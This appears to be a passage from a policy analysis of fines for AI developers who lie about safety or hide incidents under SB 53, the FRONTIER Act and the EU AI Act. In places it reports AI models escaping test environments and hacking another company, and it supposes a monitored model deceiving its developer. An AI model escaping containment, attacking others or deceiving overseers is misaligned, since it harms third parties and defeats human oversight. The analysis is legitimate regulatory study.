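
In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The responsible agency had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. On those figures, the agency caught about 6% of the potential violations at companies it was already examining. If p were 6% for the false safety statement above, the fine would have to exceed $2.2 billion.

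Employers that use hiring tools are an imperfect comparison for frontier AI developers, because there are few large developers and journalists watch them closely. The comparison works best for unreported incidents, because a developer decides for itself whether an incident is reportable, much as an employer decides whether the law covers its hiring tool.

A small fine can increase the behaviour it targets. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents who came more than ten minutes late 10 shekels per child, then less than $3, while the other four introduced no fine. Late pick-ups at the six centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in the 17th week. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and stopped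 feeling guilty once they were paying for it.

The day-care experiment is only weak evidence that a $1 million fine would become the price of lying about AI safety. It covered just ten centres, the parents' reason for being on time was consideration for people they knew, and the charge resembled a late fee. A court judgment that a company misled the public about catastrophic risk is much more serious than a charge on a monthly bill. The risk is greater with fines for late documents, which a company might come to see as a routine cost of releasing models quickly. A drafter can reduce that risk by making clear that paying the fine does not end the duty to publish.

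### Whether reputation, investors and lawsuits fill the gap

A critic of large fines would say that the calculation leaves out most of what a dishonest developer stands to lose. Customers could leave, investors could sell and victims could sue. With these losses included, the condition for deterrence becomes

p × F + q × R > G

where R is the loss of business and market value and q is the chance that the public finds out. If q is 25%, then R alone has to exceed $537 million to deter the false statement. Anthropic's market value was nearly $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Mint, so a fall of 0.03% would be enough.

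Companies caught deceiving investors about their accounts lose a great deal. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the SEC pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. They took each company's loss of market value when the news came out and subtracted the parts that reflected the correction of the accounts and expected legal penalties. They attributed the remainder to lost reputation. It was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined, which averaged $23.5 million per company. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost on average that dollar, another $2.71 from lost reputation and $0.36 from expected legal penalties.

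*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined 478 violations by publicly traded companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' market values fell by about as much as their legal penalties, which left little sign of a separate loss from damaged reputation.

This is probably because false accounts hurt people who do business with the company, such as shareholders and lenders, who then demand better terms or leave. Pollution mostly hurts neighbours, who may never have bought anything from the company. The public bears most catastrophic risk, so a false statement about it may have consequences for the company closer to those of pollution. R would then be close to zero, and the fine would have to supply almost all of the deterrence.

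Some lies about safety would hurt customers directly. A bank that runs AI agents on its own systems has good reason to care whether the developer lied about how often the agents disobey instructions. Concern for reputation should therefore deter lies about reliability more than, for example, lies about whether a model can help someone build biological weapons.

Events in 2026 give mixed evidence of how customers and investors respond to bad news about frontier developers. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, yet OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% that quarter. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic in November, above the expected range of $70 to $78, even though it faced a lawsuit from advocacy groups that accuse it and other developers of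 knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. By contrast, shares of Nvidia, Oracle and other AI-related companies fell after news that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than investors had believed.

This pattern fits the two studies, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI might have grown even faster without the hack. OpenAI also disclosed the incident itself, so customers were not reacting to an exposed lie.

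OpenAI also changed its behaviour without a fine. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents, better-isolated test environments and more spending on safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It later withdrew the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that failed its safety standards. A company that cared only about the next fortnight's revenue would not have done that. However, these steps followed an incident that would have been hard to hide because it had an outside victim, so they are weaker evidence about what a developer does when only its own staff know about a problem.

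Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer that skimps on safety keeps all the gain while its rivals bear part of the reputational loss, so each company has less reason to be careful than would be best for the industry as a whole.

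Lawsuits could cost a developer far more than SB 53's fine. California is seeking disgorgement, which would directly remove OpenAI's gain, and at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm from its chatbot, according to the Associated Press. But California did not sue until November, four months after the hack became public, and OpenAI disputes the case. The state may also struggle to trace particular profits to a false statement, as the SEC can struggle to do.

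Anthropic's public shareholders can now also bring securities suits if it misleads them. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027. Reputation and litigation do little to deter a developer from failing to report an incident, because both q and p are low when nobody outside the company knows that anything happened.

### Whether large fines make developers promise and report less

A fine of $537 million could deter developers from lying, but it could also make them less willing to make specific promises. SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize a developer for departing from its own framework, so each specific promise in that framework creates a possible violation.

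Suppose a framework contains 40 specific commitments, and the developer has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. It should expect 0.8 breaches a year. At p = 25% and a fine of $1 million, those accidents would cost an average of $200,000 a year, which is little to a large developer. With a fine of $537 million, they would cost about $107 million a year. That would give the developer a strong reason to replace specific commitments, such as "we will test every model for ten days", with vague ones, such as "we will test models as appropriate".

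The argument that large fines lead companies to say less applies only to fines for broken promises. A large fine for leaving something out pushes a company to write more. Securities law penalises misleading omissions, and Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250. Longer documents are not always more informative, since a company can bury a known problem in a list of hypothetical ones. Still, Anthropic's prospectus suggests that companies do not always respond to legal risk by saying less.

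Frameworks in use since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 provide little evidence on whether the law leads companies to write vaguely. In its February dispute with the Midas Project, OpenAI admitted that its wording on safeguards was ambiguous. The dispute shows that a vague clause can help a company under the current law, but not that OpenAI wrote the clause vaguely because of the law.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The word "dramatically" leaves the company a lot of discretion. Yet Rijo reported that Anthropic told investors in November it might "imminently" meet the definition, so the threshold is at least definite enough for the company to recognise that it is close. It said this in a securities filing, where the penalty for concealing a known risk is much larger than under SB 53.

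Neither example shows what a larger fine would do. A $1 million cap gives a developer almost no reason to rewrite its framework in vaguer terms, so even if frameworks stay specific under SB 53, they might not under a $500 million cap. Developers must publish and explain material changes to their frameworks, so researchers could measure any shift by counting the numerical thresholds, named tests and deadlines in each version. They would have to separate the effect of the fine from other reasons for revising a framework, such as competition or more capable models.

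Fines may lead developers to make fewer or vaguer promises. A drafter can limit this by requiring certain content, so that vagueness is itself a breach. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" partly does this. Setting a higher fine for false statements than for accidental departures from commitments would also help, since a developer can avoid lying without making fewer promises.

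Large fines could also discourage incident reports when a report would expose another breach. Suppose a developer finds a serious incident caused by a departure from its framework. If it reports the incident, there is an 80% chance that it will be fined $1 million for the departure. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the state will discover both the departure and the failure to report, and fine it $1 million for each. The expected fine is $800,000 for reporting and $200,000 for staying silent, so the developer saves money by not reporting.

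Raising both fines equally does not help, because the developer's incentive to report depends on the ratio between them. At $537 million each, the expected cost is about $430 million for reporting the incident and $107 million for hiding it, so the developer now saves far more by hiding it. With these probabilities, reporting is cheaper only if the fine for concealment is more than seven times the fine for the departure. If a developer that reports promptly gets half off the fine for the departure, as the EPA's best discount would allow, a ratio of just over three is enough. SB 53 caps the fine for each breach at $1 million.

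## Choosing between a fixed cap and a share of revenue, training cost or gain

California's SB 53 sets the same maximum fine, $1 million per violation, for every company subject to its penalties. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and about 0.0014% for one with $70 billion. The last column of the table gives the cap that would equal 0.2% of each company's revenue.

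| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | $1 million |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | $10 million |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | $100 million |
| $70 billion | 0.0014% | $140 million |
| $200 billion | 0.0005% | $400 million |

The last row represents a company about the size of Meta, which develops AI models and runs Facebook and Instagram. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*.

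Raising the fixed cap does not solve the problem. In the deterrence example, the false safety statement required a fine of about $537 million for a company with $70 billion in revenue. That fine is more than the annual revenue of a company at the threshold. For one clause to suit both companies, the legislature has to base the cap on something that differs between them.

| Base | What a court measures | Who can verify it | How a company could shrink it |
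|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Only the breach | Nobody needs to | It can't, although inflation will |
| Share of revenue | Sales in the previous year | Outside auditors, if the company has published accounts; otherwise mainly the company | Put the model in a subsidiary with few sales, or book sales through a partner |
| Share of training cost | Computing power used, multiplied by a price | The developer and whoever supplied the chips | Leave out failed runs and experiments, or claim a low price |
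| Multiple of gain | Costs avoided and profit made through the breach | A court, using internal plans and expert witnesses | Argue that it would have made the money anyway |

### A share of revenue

Revenue is a reasonable base when the gain from a breach grows with revenue. In the false-statement example, the fine needed at a 25% chance of being caught is about 0.77% of annual revenue, whether the company earns $500 million or $70 billion. A percentage cap rises as the company's revenue grows, while a dollar cap stays the same until the legislature amends it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a skipped document, because a larger company doesn't save much more staff time than a smaller one by not writing it.

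The statute also has to define revenue and specify which year's revenue counts. Under a 3% cap, the $20 billion disagreement over OpenAI's annualised revenue would change the maximum penalty by $600 million. If a company's revenue grows from $10 billion to $70 billion in a year and the law uses the previous year's figure, the cap is $300 million instead of $2.1 billion.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a percentage cap on fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes frontier models. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

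The two figures, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is €15 million, so a provider with €100 million in turnover could owe up to 15% of it. The Commission can always impose a smaller fine.

For a developer with $70 billion in revenue, 3% is $2.1 billion, or 2,100 times SB 53's cap. A fine that large would deter the false statement in the example if the chance of paying it were above about 6.4%.

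The Commission can fine a provider if it shows that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties under the act, ignored a request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused to take a required measure, or denied access to a model that the Commission wanted to evaluate. When setting the fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

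Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets a lower tier of fines for companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities, or to the private bodies that check high-risk AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* puts the cap for this tier at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* puts the same article's cap for breaching most of the duties on high-risk systems at 3% or €15 million.

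A company that breaks one of those duties and then lies about it to a national authority therefore raises its maximum fine by only about a third. That is a poor model for a disclosure law, where the fine for hiding a breach often has to be several times the fine for the breach. Article 101 is somewhat better, because misleading the Commission carries the same 3% as any other breach.

The Commission's power to fine model providers took effect on August 2, 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission had not announced a fine by early November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic on November 6 how many times their models had escaped test environments and which of those incidents had occurred in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen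 said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said that requests for information are the usual first step and that formal investigations could follow.

### What the EU has charged for bad disclosures

Other EU laws have had percentage caps for longer, and the Commission has fined companies under those laws for misinforming regulators or the public. Its fines have generally been well below the caps.

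The nearest precedent for fining a company over a false safety statement comes from Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. In 2014 Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing the merger, that it would be unable to reliably match users' accounts on the two services. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with Facebook identities. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined Facebook €110 million for two infringements, according to the Commission's *Mergers* (2017).

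Facebook's fine was half the maximum of 1% of annual revenue, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined €110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*. Facebook therefore paid about 0.5% of its revenue, after credit for admitting the breach and waiving some procedural rights. At the same rate, a developer with $70 billion in revenue would pay $350 million. That exceeds the $134 million gain in the false-statement example, but the developer would still profit on average if it expected to be fined only one time in four.

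Until 2004 the maximum fine was a fixed €50,000, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017). Facebook's fine was 2,200 times that. But the Commission fined no one under the higher cap for its first 13 years, and the Facebook case arose from a change that WhatsApp had announced publicly. If the companies had never linked the accounts, the Commission might not have learned that the statement was false.

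The second case concerns X, the social network owned by Elon Musk. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the act. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) divides the sum into three:

- €45 million for a "verified" badge that misled users about which accounts were authentic
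- €40 million for keeping qualified researchers from public data
- €35 million for an advertising archive that people could not search properly or rely on

The Commission did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released a copy with X's turnover and the percentages blacked out. In the remaining text, the Commission states that the three fines together did not exceed 6% of the 2024 turnover of X Holdings, a parent company. That turnover must therefore have been at least €2 billion, so the largest single fine was at most 2.25% of it. That fine was probably a much smaller share of the whole group's turnover.

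Officials said they based the amount on the nature of the breaches, not on X's turnover (Eunews, 2025). The decision gives X credit because the law was new. It does take X's size into account, reasoning that a fine must be significant to deter a group with such resources. It also lists ways X may have profited, such as subscriptions to the badge, but does not quantify those gains.

Two later DSA cases more closely resemble a case about a deficient AI safety framework. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million because its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July it fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*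 (Jahangir, 2026) reported that AliExpress had overstated how well its systems detected and removed illegal goods. The AliExpress fine also covered failures to reduce the risks, so it did not penalize only a bad document.

After the Temu decision, officials stressed that the 6% cap was a maximum, not a target, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. A drafter who copies Article 101 should likewise not expect fines near its 3% cap. The number of cases is also small. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counted 20 preliminary findings of a breach under the DSA and only three companies fined, although some other cases are still open and some companies have avoided a fine by changing their services.

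### A share of training cost

The final version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the penalty for a later violation at 30%. That cost would have been calculated from average market rates for cloud services at the time of training, so a developer with its own cheap data centres could not have claimed a lower figure.

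Those caps applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A late document would rarely have met those conditions. The percentages are therefore a precedent for how to calculate a fine, but not for how large the fine for a missing report should be.

A rough calculation shows what the formula produces. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model, then costs

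10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 × $2 = about $139 million

The cap would be $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the 10% cap on a first violation would be $100 million. That is 100 times SB 53's cap but less than a fifth of the $537 million in the false-statement example. The 10% cap would reach $537 million only if training cost about $5.4 billion.

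One advantage of this base is that developers already have to count operations to know whether the law covers them. A regulator can also roughly check the count against the number of chips and the length of the run. Disputes would be about what the count should include. A developer may run many experiments before the final training run, or use one expensive model to generate training data for another, and its lawyers would try to exclude both.

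Training cost is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. If the price of computing power halves, so does the cap, even though the model is no safer. The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with fewer operations than its threshold if a developer could expect them to perform as well as a model at the threshold. A cap based on training cost would have been lower for such a model than for a less efficient one with the same abilities.

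Some breaches don't involve a particular model whose training cost could set the penalty. A developer might publish no framework, or make a false statement about its safety practices in general. The law would need a default for these cases, such as the training cost of the most expensive model the company trained in the previous three years.

The RAISE Act's original caps of $10 million and $30 million were fixed sums, but they equal what SB 1047's percentages would give for a model that cost $100 million to train. This suggests that the drafters had a share of training cost in mind. The amended act's lower caps no longer match those percentages for such a model.

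### A multiple of the gain

Of the possible bases for a cap, gain best fits deterrence theory. The SEC's alternative cap uses this base, but only at one times the gain. Even with disgorgement, that deters only when the chance of being caught exceeds roughly 50%. To deter violations that are less likely to be caught, a statute could set the cap at, for example, five times the gain and let the court choose a figure below it.

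Some gains are easy to prove. If a developer skips an outside evaluation that it promised in its framework, the evaluator's quote shows the cost it avoided. If it lies to avoid a delay, release schedules and revenue forecasts may show what the delay would have cost. The gain from an unreported incident is much harder to prove, as it was in the DuPont case.

The gain from a breach can also be close to zero even when the breach is serious. The Commission concluded that it would have approved the WhatsApp merger even if Facebook had told the truth about matching accounts, so a fine based on what Facebook gained from the misstatement might have been zero. Because the cap was based on turnover, the Commission could still punish the misstatement, on the ground that a regulator needs accurate facts to do its work.

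A cap based on gain therefore works better with a fallback. Australia adopted a cap of this kind for its competition law in 2022. The maximum is the greater of a fixed sum and three times the benefit from the breach. If a court cannot determine the benefit, it uses 30% of the company's turnover during the breach in place of the second figure. This gives the company a reason to produce evidence of its gain, since the fallback usually produces a higher maximum.

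### Three developers that are hard to fit

The table applies the formulas to four invented companies. The third column uses the EU's 3% or €15 million, and the fourth uses SB 1047's 10% for a first violation.

| Developer | SB 53 | Share of revenue | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent company with $70 billion in revenue and a model that cost $1 billion | $1 million | $2.1 billion | $100 million |
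| Laboratory with $1 billion in revenue and a model that cost $1 billion, in a group with $200 billion | $1 million | $6 billion on the group's revenue; $30 million on its own | $100 million |
| Company with $100 million in revenue and a model that cost $1 billion | No fine | €15 million | $100 million |
| Open-weight developer with $20 million in revenue and a model that cost $200 million | No fine | €15 million | $20 million |

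**A laboratory inside a conglomerate.** The cap is 200 times larger if the law counts the whole group's turnover. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads Article 101 as doing so. In the X case, the company argued that only its Irish subsidiary counted, but the Commission treated the subsidiary, its parent companies and Musk as a "single economic unit" and made them jointly liable. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) traces this approach to EU competition law, which presumes that a parent company controls a subsidiary it fully owns.

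Basing the cap on the whole group's revenue prevents a company from lowering it by putting its model in a subsidiary with few sales. It also makes sense when the parent paid for the training and uses the model to sell advertising or cloud services. But the cap for an AI breach would then depend on advertising revenue, and a group with several unrelated businesses could face a cap of $6 billion for a breach by a laboratory that sells very little. A drafter can use group revenue for the cap and require the judge to consider how much of the group benefited.

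The Commission asked for the turnover of everything Musk controlled, but X supplied only the figure for X Holdings. The fines were low enough that the missing figure did not matter, but it would have mattered for a larger fine. A statute should therefore let a court estimate revenue when a company does not provide it.

For a developer with large spending and little revenue, training cost is the better measure for setting a cap. A percentage of revenue alone would give the third company in the table a cap of $3 million. The EU's fixed alternative raises this to €15 million, which is still only about 1.5% of what the company spent on the model. The FRONTIER Act already uses AI spending over 36 months to determine whether a developer is large, and a penalty clause could use the same figure. If the company had spent $3 billion in that period, a cap of 1% would be $30 million.

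An AI company with little revenue may still gain a lot from a false safety statement, because it depends on investors. If the lie helped it raise $2 billion, that money would not appear in its sales. The SEC could act against the company for misleading investors, but a penalty under an AI statute would not reflect the gain if it were based only on revenue.

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights so that anyone can download and run the model. It may earn nothing directly from the model, or earn money from it indirectly by selling chips or cloud services. Revenue and gain are then hard to connect to the release, but training cost is not.

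A developer can also build on weights that somebody else published. SB 53 counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards its threshold, so a company that spends $2 million adapting a model that cost another company $1 billion might count as having a frontier model. A 10% penalty would be $200,000 if based on the company's own spending, or about $100 million if based on the full cost. A clause based on training cost has to specify which cost applies. The company's own spending seems fairer for a missing document, but it would be a weak deterrent to lying about what the adapted model can do.

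### The case for a fixed cap

The strengths of a fixed cap are easiest to see in small cases. Suppose a developer with $70 billion in revenue carelessly posts a transparency report three weeks late. The delay saved perhaps a few days of staff time, and the public could see that the report was missing. A cap of 3% of revenue would expose the developer to a $2.1 billion penalty. No sensible judge would impose that, but a prosecutor who can threaten it may get a $50 million settlement, and a company with a good defence may pay to avoid the risk.

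A fixed cap also gives a court less to decide. The parties do not have to argue about which subsidiaries count, how a partnership should book its sales or what a training run cost. As soon as the law passes, a company, its lenders and its insurers know the maximum penalty for each violation, although under SB 53 they do not know how a court would count violations.

Revenue is also a crude measure of wealth. Two developers with $10 billion in sales would face the same 3% cap of $300 million, even if one made $3 billion in profit and the other lost $3 billion. This matters in practice because several of the largest AI companies have spent more than they earned.

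The EU's record somewhat supports this side. If the Commission can fine companies up to 6% of revenue but usually fines them far less, the percentage may matter less than the regulator's willingness to act. A fixed cap of a few hundred million euros would have permitted the X and Temu fines but not the AliExpress fine. To permit that one, lawmakers would have had to guess the right order of magnitude years earlier, and the old €50,000 limit on fines for misleading merger information shows how inadequate such guesses can become.

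These arguments are persuasive for late and missing documents, where the gain is small and does not grow much with the company's size, but weak for false statements and hidden incidents. A statute could keep a fixed cap for late paperwork and set the cap for false statements and concealment at the highest of a fixed sum, a percentage of group revenue and a multiple of the gain. A share of AI spending could replace the share of revenue for companies that sell little.

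### How large a fine the Constitution allows

A large fine must comply with the Excessive Fines Clause of the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution. The Supreme Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the clause binds the states as well as the federal government. The clause also covers civil penalties meant at least partly to punish. California's constitution has a similar ban.

The leading federal case concerns a missing report. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, although the law required travellers to report any sum above $10,000. The money was lawful and he was allowed to take it abroad. The government sought to keep all of it, but in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this would be unconstitutional because the forfeiture was grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence.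 The maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000, and the only harm was that the government was deprived of a piece of information.

An AI developer fined for a missing document would argue that, like Bajakajian, it had only withheld information. The government's best answer is that Bajakajian's declaration would have told customs officers about a lawful journey, while an incident report may be the only way for a state to learn of a danger in time to act. That answer is convincing when a developer hides an incident, but much less so when it provides a list of supported languages late.

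California courts use four factors from *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005) to decide whether a fine is excessive. The company had given free cigarettes to 14,834 people at six public events, and the trial court fined it about $14.8 million, or roughly $1,000 per person. The California Supreme Court agreed that the company had broken the law but sent the fine back to the trial court to examine whether it was excessive. The table applies the factors to two fines on a developer with $70 billion in revenue.

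| Factor | $2.1 billion for a report that was three weeks late through carelessness | $537 million for a deliberate lie about a biological weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant's culpability | Low | High |
| The relationship between the harm and the penalty | The public waited three weeks | People relied on a test that never took place, though no disaster followed |
| Penalties under similar statutes | At most $1 million in California and $3 million in New York for one violation | The SEC's gain-based cap would allow $134 million, plus disgorgement |
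| The defendant's ability to pay | Strong | Strong |

The first fine would almost certainly fail, because its only justification is the company's wealth. The second has a fair chance of being upheld, although a court might consider four times the gain excessive when other statutes allow less. The state would have to justify the multiple, for example with evidence of how rarely such lies are discovered.

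In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld a penalty of this size, about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. That was less than half of one percent of the company's net worth. The penalty covered more than 240,000 separate violations at $1,250 each, and patients had been injured. A developer that made one false statement before any harm occurred would argue that both facts distinguish its case.

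California courts consider a defendant's ability to pay when deciding whether a fine is excessive, but the Supreme Court in *Bajakajian* did not decide whether a defendant's wealth matters under the federal Excessive Fines Clause. A federal statute that bases fines on revenue would therefore be safer from challenge if it used revenue only to set the cap and required the judge to justify the amount by the gain, the risk and the company's conduct.

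Judges normally apply these tests to the fine a court has imposed, so a high cap is not invalid merely because someone could misuse it. A US court that finds a fine unconstitutional can only strike it down or send it back for reduction, whereas under Article 101 the EU's Court of Justice can also increase a fine it considers too small.

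## Setting different penalties for knowing and negligent breaches

Courts consider a company's culpability when they decide whether a fine is excessive. A legislature can also write culpability into the penalty clause by setting a low cap for honest mistakes and a much higher one for lies.

Suppose a transparency report states that a model gave no useful help in 200 attempts to obtain instructions for a biological weapon, when in fact it helped in 30. The head of testing, who wrote the report, could have had any of these states of mind:

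- Knowledge: she had read the 30 transcripts and published the claim anyway.
- Recklessness: a colleague warned her that some transcripts looked alarming, and she published without opening them.
- Negligence: nobody warned her, but a careful tester would have read a sample of the transcripts, and she did not.
- No fault: she followed every accepted method, and the error lay in an outside supplier's scoring software, where no reasonable check would have found it. The company would owe a fine only under strict liability.

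The government can prove negligence by comparing what the company did with ordinary good practice, but proving knowledge requires evidence of what somebody at the company believed on the day of publication.

### How a company can know something that no employee knows

Courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge. This rule is easy to apply when one person knows all the relevant facts, but safety information at a large developer is usually spread across many people. One engineer may know that the safety tests ran with web access switched off, and another may know that the released model has web access. A third employee, who knows neither fact, writes that the company tested the model as released. The company then has all the information needed to show that the statement is false, even though no employee lied.

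Courts disagree about whether a company's knowledge includes the combined knowledge of its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court rejected that approach for false claims against the government, because it could turn several employees' innocent knowledge into a company's fraud. A statute that uses "knowing" should therefore specify whether employees' knowledge can be combined.

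Automated monitoring makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer's software flags 2,000 suspicious transcripts a day and staff read 100 of them. One flagged transcript shows the model deceiving its developer, but nobody reads it for 20 days. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. If the flag counts as discovery, the report is already five days late when someone first reads the transcript, but if only a human can discover an incident, the developer still has 15 days.

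The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour clock starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". This wording does not settle whether a company learns a fact when its software records it. It is even less clear whether the clock starts when an AI system reviews the logs and concludes that an incident has occurred. The rules on corporate knowledge developed around human employees, so a drafter should specify when the clock starts, for example a fixed number of days after an alert.

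Some other provisions would help the government prove knowledge. SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and to share those reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A concern raised this way therefore leaves a dated record that senior people received it. The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audits would have a similar effect, since a company that has received an auditor's list of departures from its framework can hardly claim later that it didn't know about them.

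### Which false statements escape each rule

SB 53's good-faith exception protects only statements that are also reasonable, so its ban on false statements is close to a negligence standard.

Section 4(e) of the July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has almost the same exception but covers only false statements that a developer makes "knowingly" in a transparency report.

| Statement by a large developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) |
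|---|---|---|
| A lie about a safety test in a transparency report | Breach | Breach |
| The same lie in a framework or an interview | Breach | Escapes |
| A careless false claim about a test in a transparency report | Breach | Escapes |
| A claim that the author suspects is false, though the available evidence supports it | Breach, because it lacks good faith | Probably escapes, because suspicion is not knowledge |
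| An honest and reasonable mistake | Escapes | Escapes |
| A deliberate misstatement of the languages a model supports | Escapes, because it does not concern catastrophic risk | Breach |

The last row shows that the federal rule is broader in one respect. It covers every subject a transparency report must include and does not require the error to be material.

The July bill also uses different standards for different documents. A company that carelessly gives a false address in its registration statement owes $10,000 a day, because that penalty has no knowledge requirement. A very large developer can owe up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation in its response to an outside verifier, again without proof of knowledge. But if the same developer carelessly misstates the results of a biological weapons test in its transparency report, section 4(e) does not apply.

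The government could try to avoid the knowledge requirement by relying on section 4(d), which requires the report to include information on the results of each risk assessment. A report with the wrong results arguably breaks that rule whatever its author believed. The company would reply that Congress dealt with inaccurate reports in section 4(e), and that the general duty in section 4(d) should not make section 4(e)'s knowledge requirement pointless.

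#### Whether the exception adds anything to a knowledge standard

If "knowingly" means that the developer knew the statement was inaccurate, the good-faith exception would rarely apply, because a person who knows that a claim is false can seldom make it in good faith. The exception might protect harmless simplifications, such as rounding 96.2% to 96%, which SB 53 deals with by requiring that a false statement be material. It might also protect a company whose report's author didn't know what a colleague knew, if a court treats their combined knowledge as the company's.

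The overlap could also weaken the knowledge requirement. Courts try to give every clause some effect, so a government lawyer could argue that "knowingly" refers only to making the statement, not to its falsity. Liability would then depend on the exception, and the federal rule would become a negligence rule like California's. The drafting leaves room for this argument, but it would probably fail because courts usually apply "knowingly" to the facts that make conduct wrongful.

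The burden of proof could also differ, because the government would have to prove knowledge, whereas a defendant usually has to prove that an exception applies. A drafter who wants a knowledge standard should delete the exception and add the word "material", while one who wants a negligence standard should delete "knowingly".

### SB 53's discarded tiers

SB 53 went through three penalty designs in the summer of 2025. The July 8 version left the dollar amounts blank but provided a separate cap for "willful or reckless" violations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes the tiers that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to put in its place. They depended on what the developer knew and whether the violation created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe:

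| | No such danger | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation | Lowest tier | Middle tier |
| Knowing violation | Middle tier | Highest tier |

The committee gave late publication of a report as an example of a violation in the lowest tier. A developer would have had 30 days after notice from the attorney general to correct a violation in that tier before facing a penalty.

This design had two weaknesses. It put a deliberate lie that endangered nobody in the same tier as an innocent mistake that endangered people. It also appears to have moved reckless developers to a lower tier, because recklessness triggered the higher cap in the July 8 text but is not the same as knowledge. The SEC's tiers avoid the second problem by treating deliberate and reckless disregard alike.

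An amendment that FastDemocracy dates to July 17 added the tiers to the bill. By September 5, a single cap of $1 million, based on severity, had replaced them. The same committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysis for September 11 lists the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill at the time, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators therefore probably dropped the tiers as part of a political compromise, and the committee's list does not suggest that they had found the tiers unworkable.

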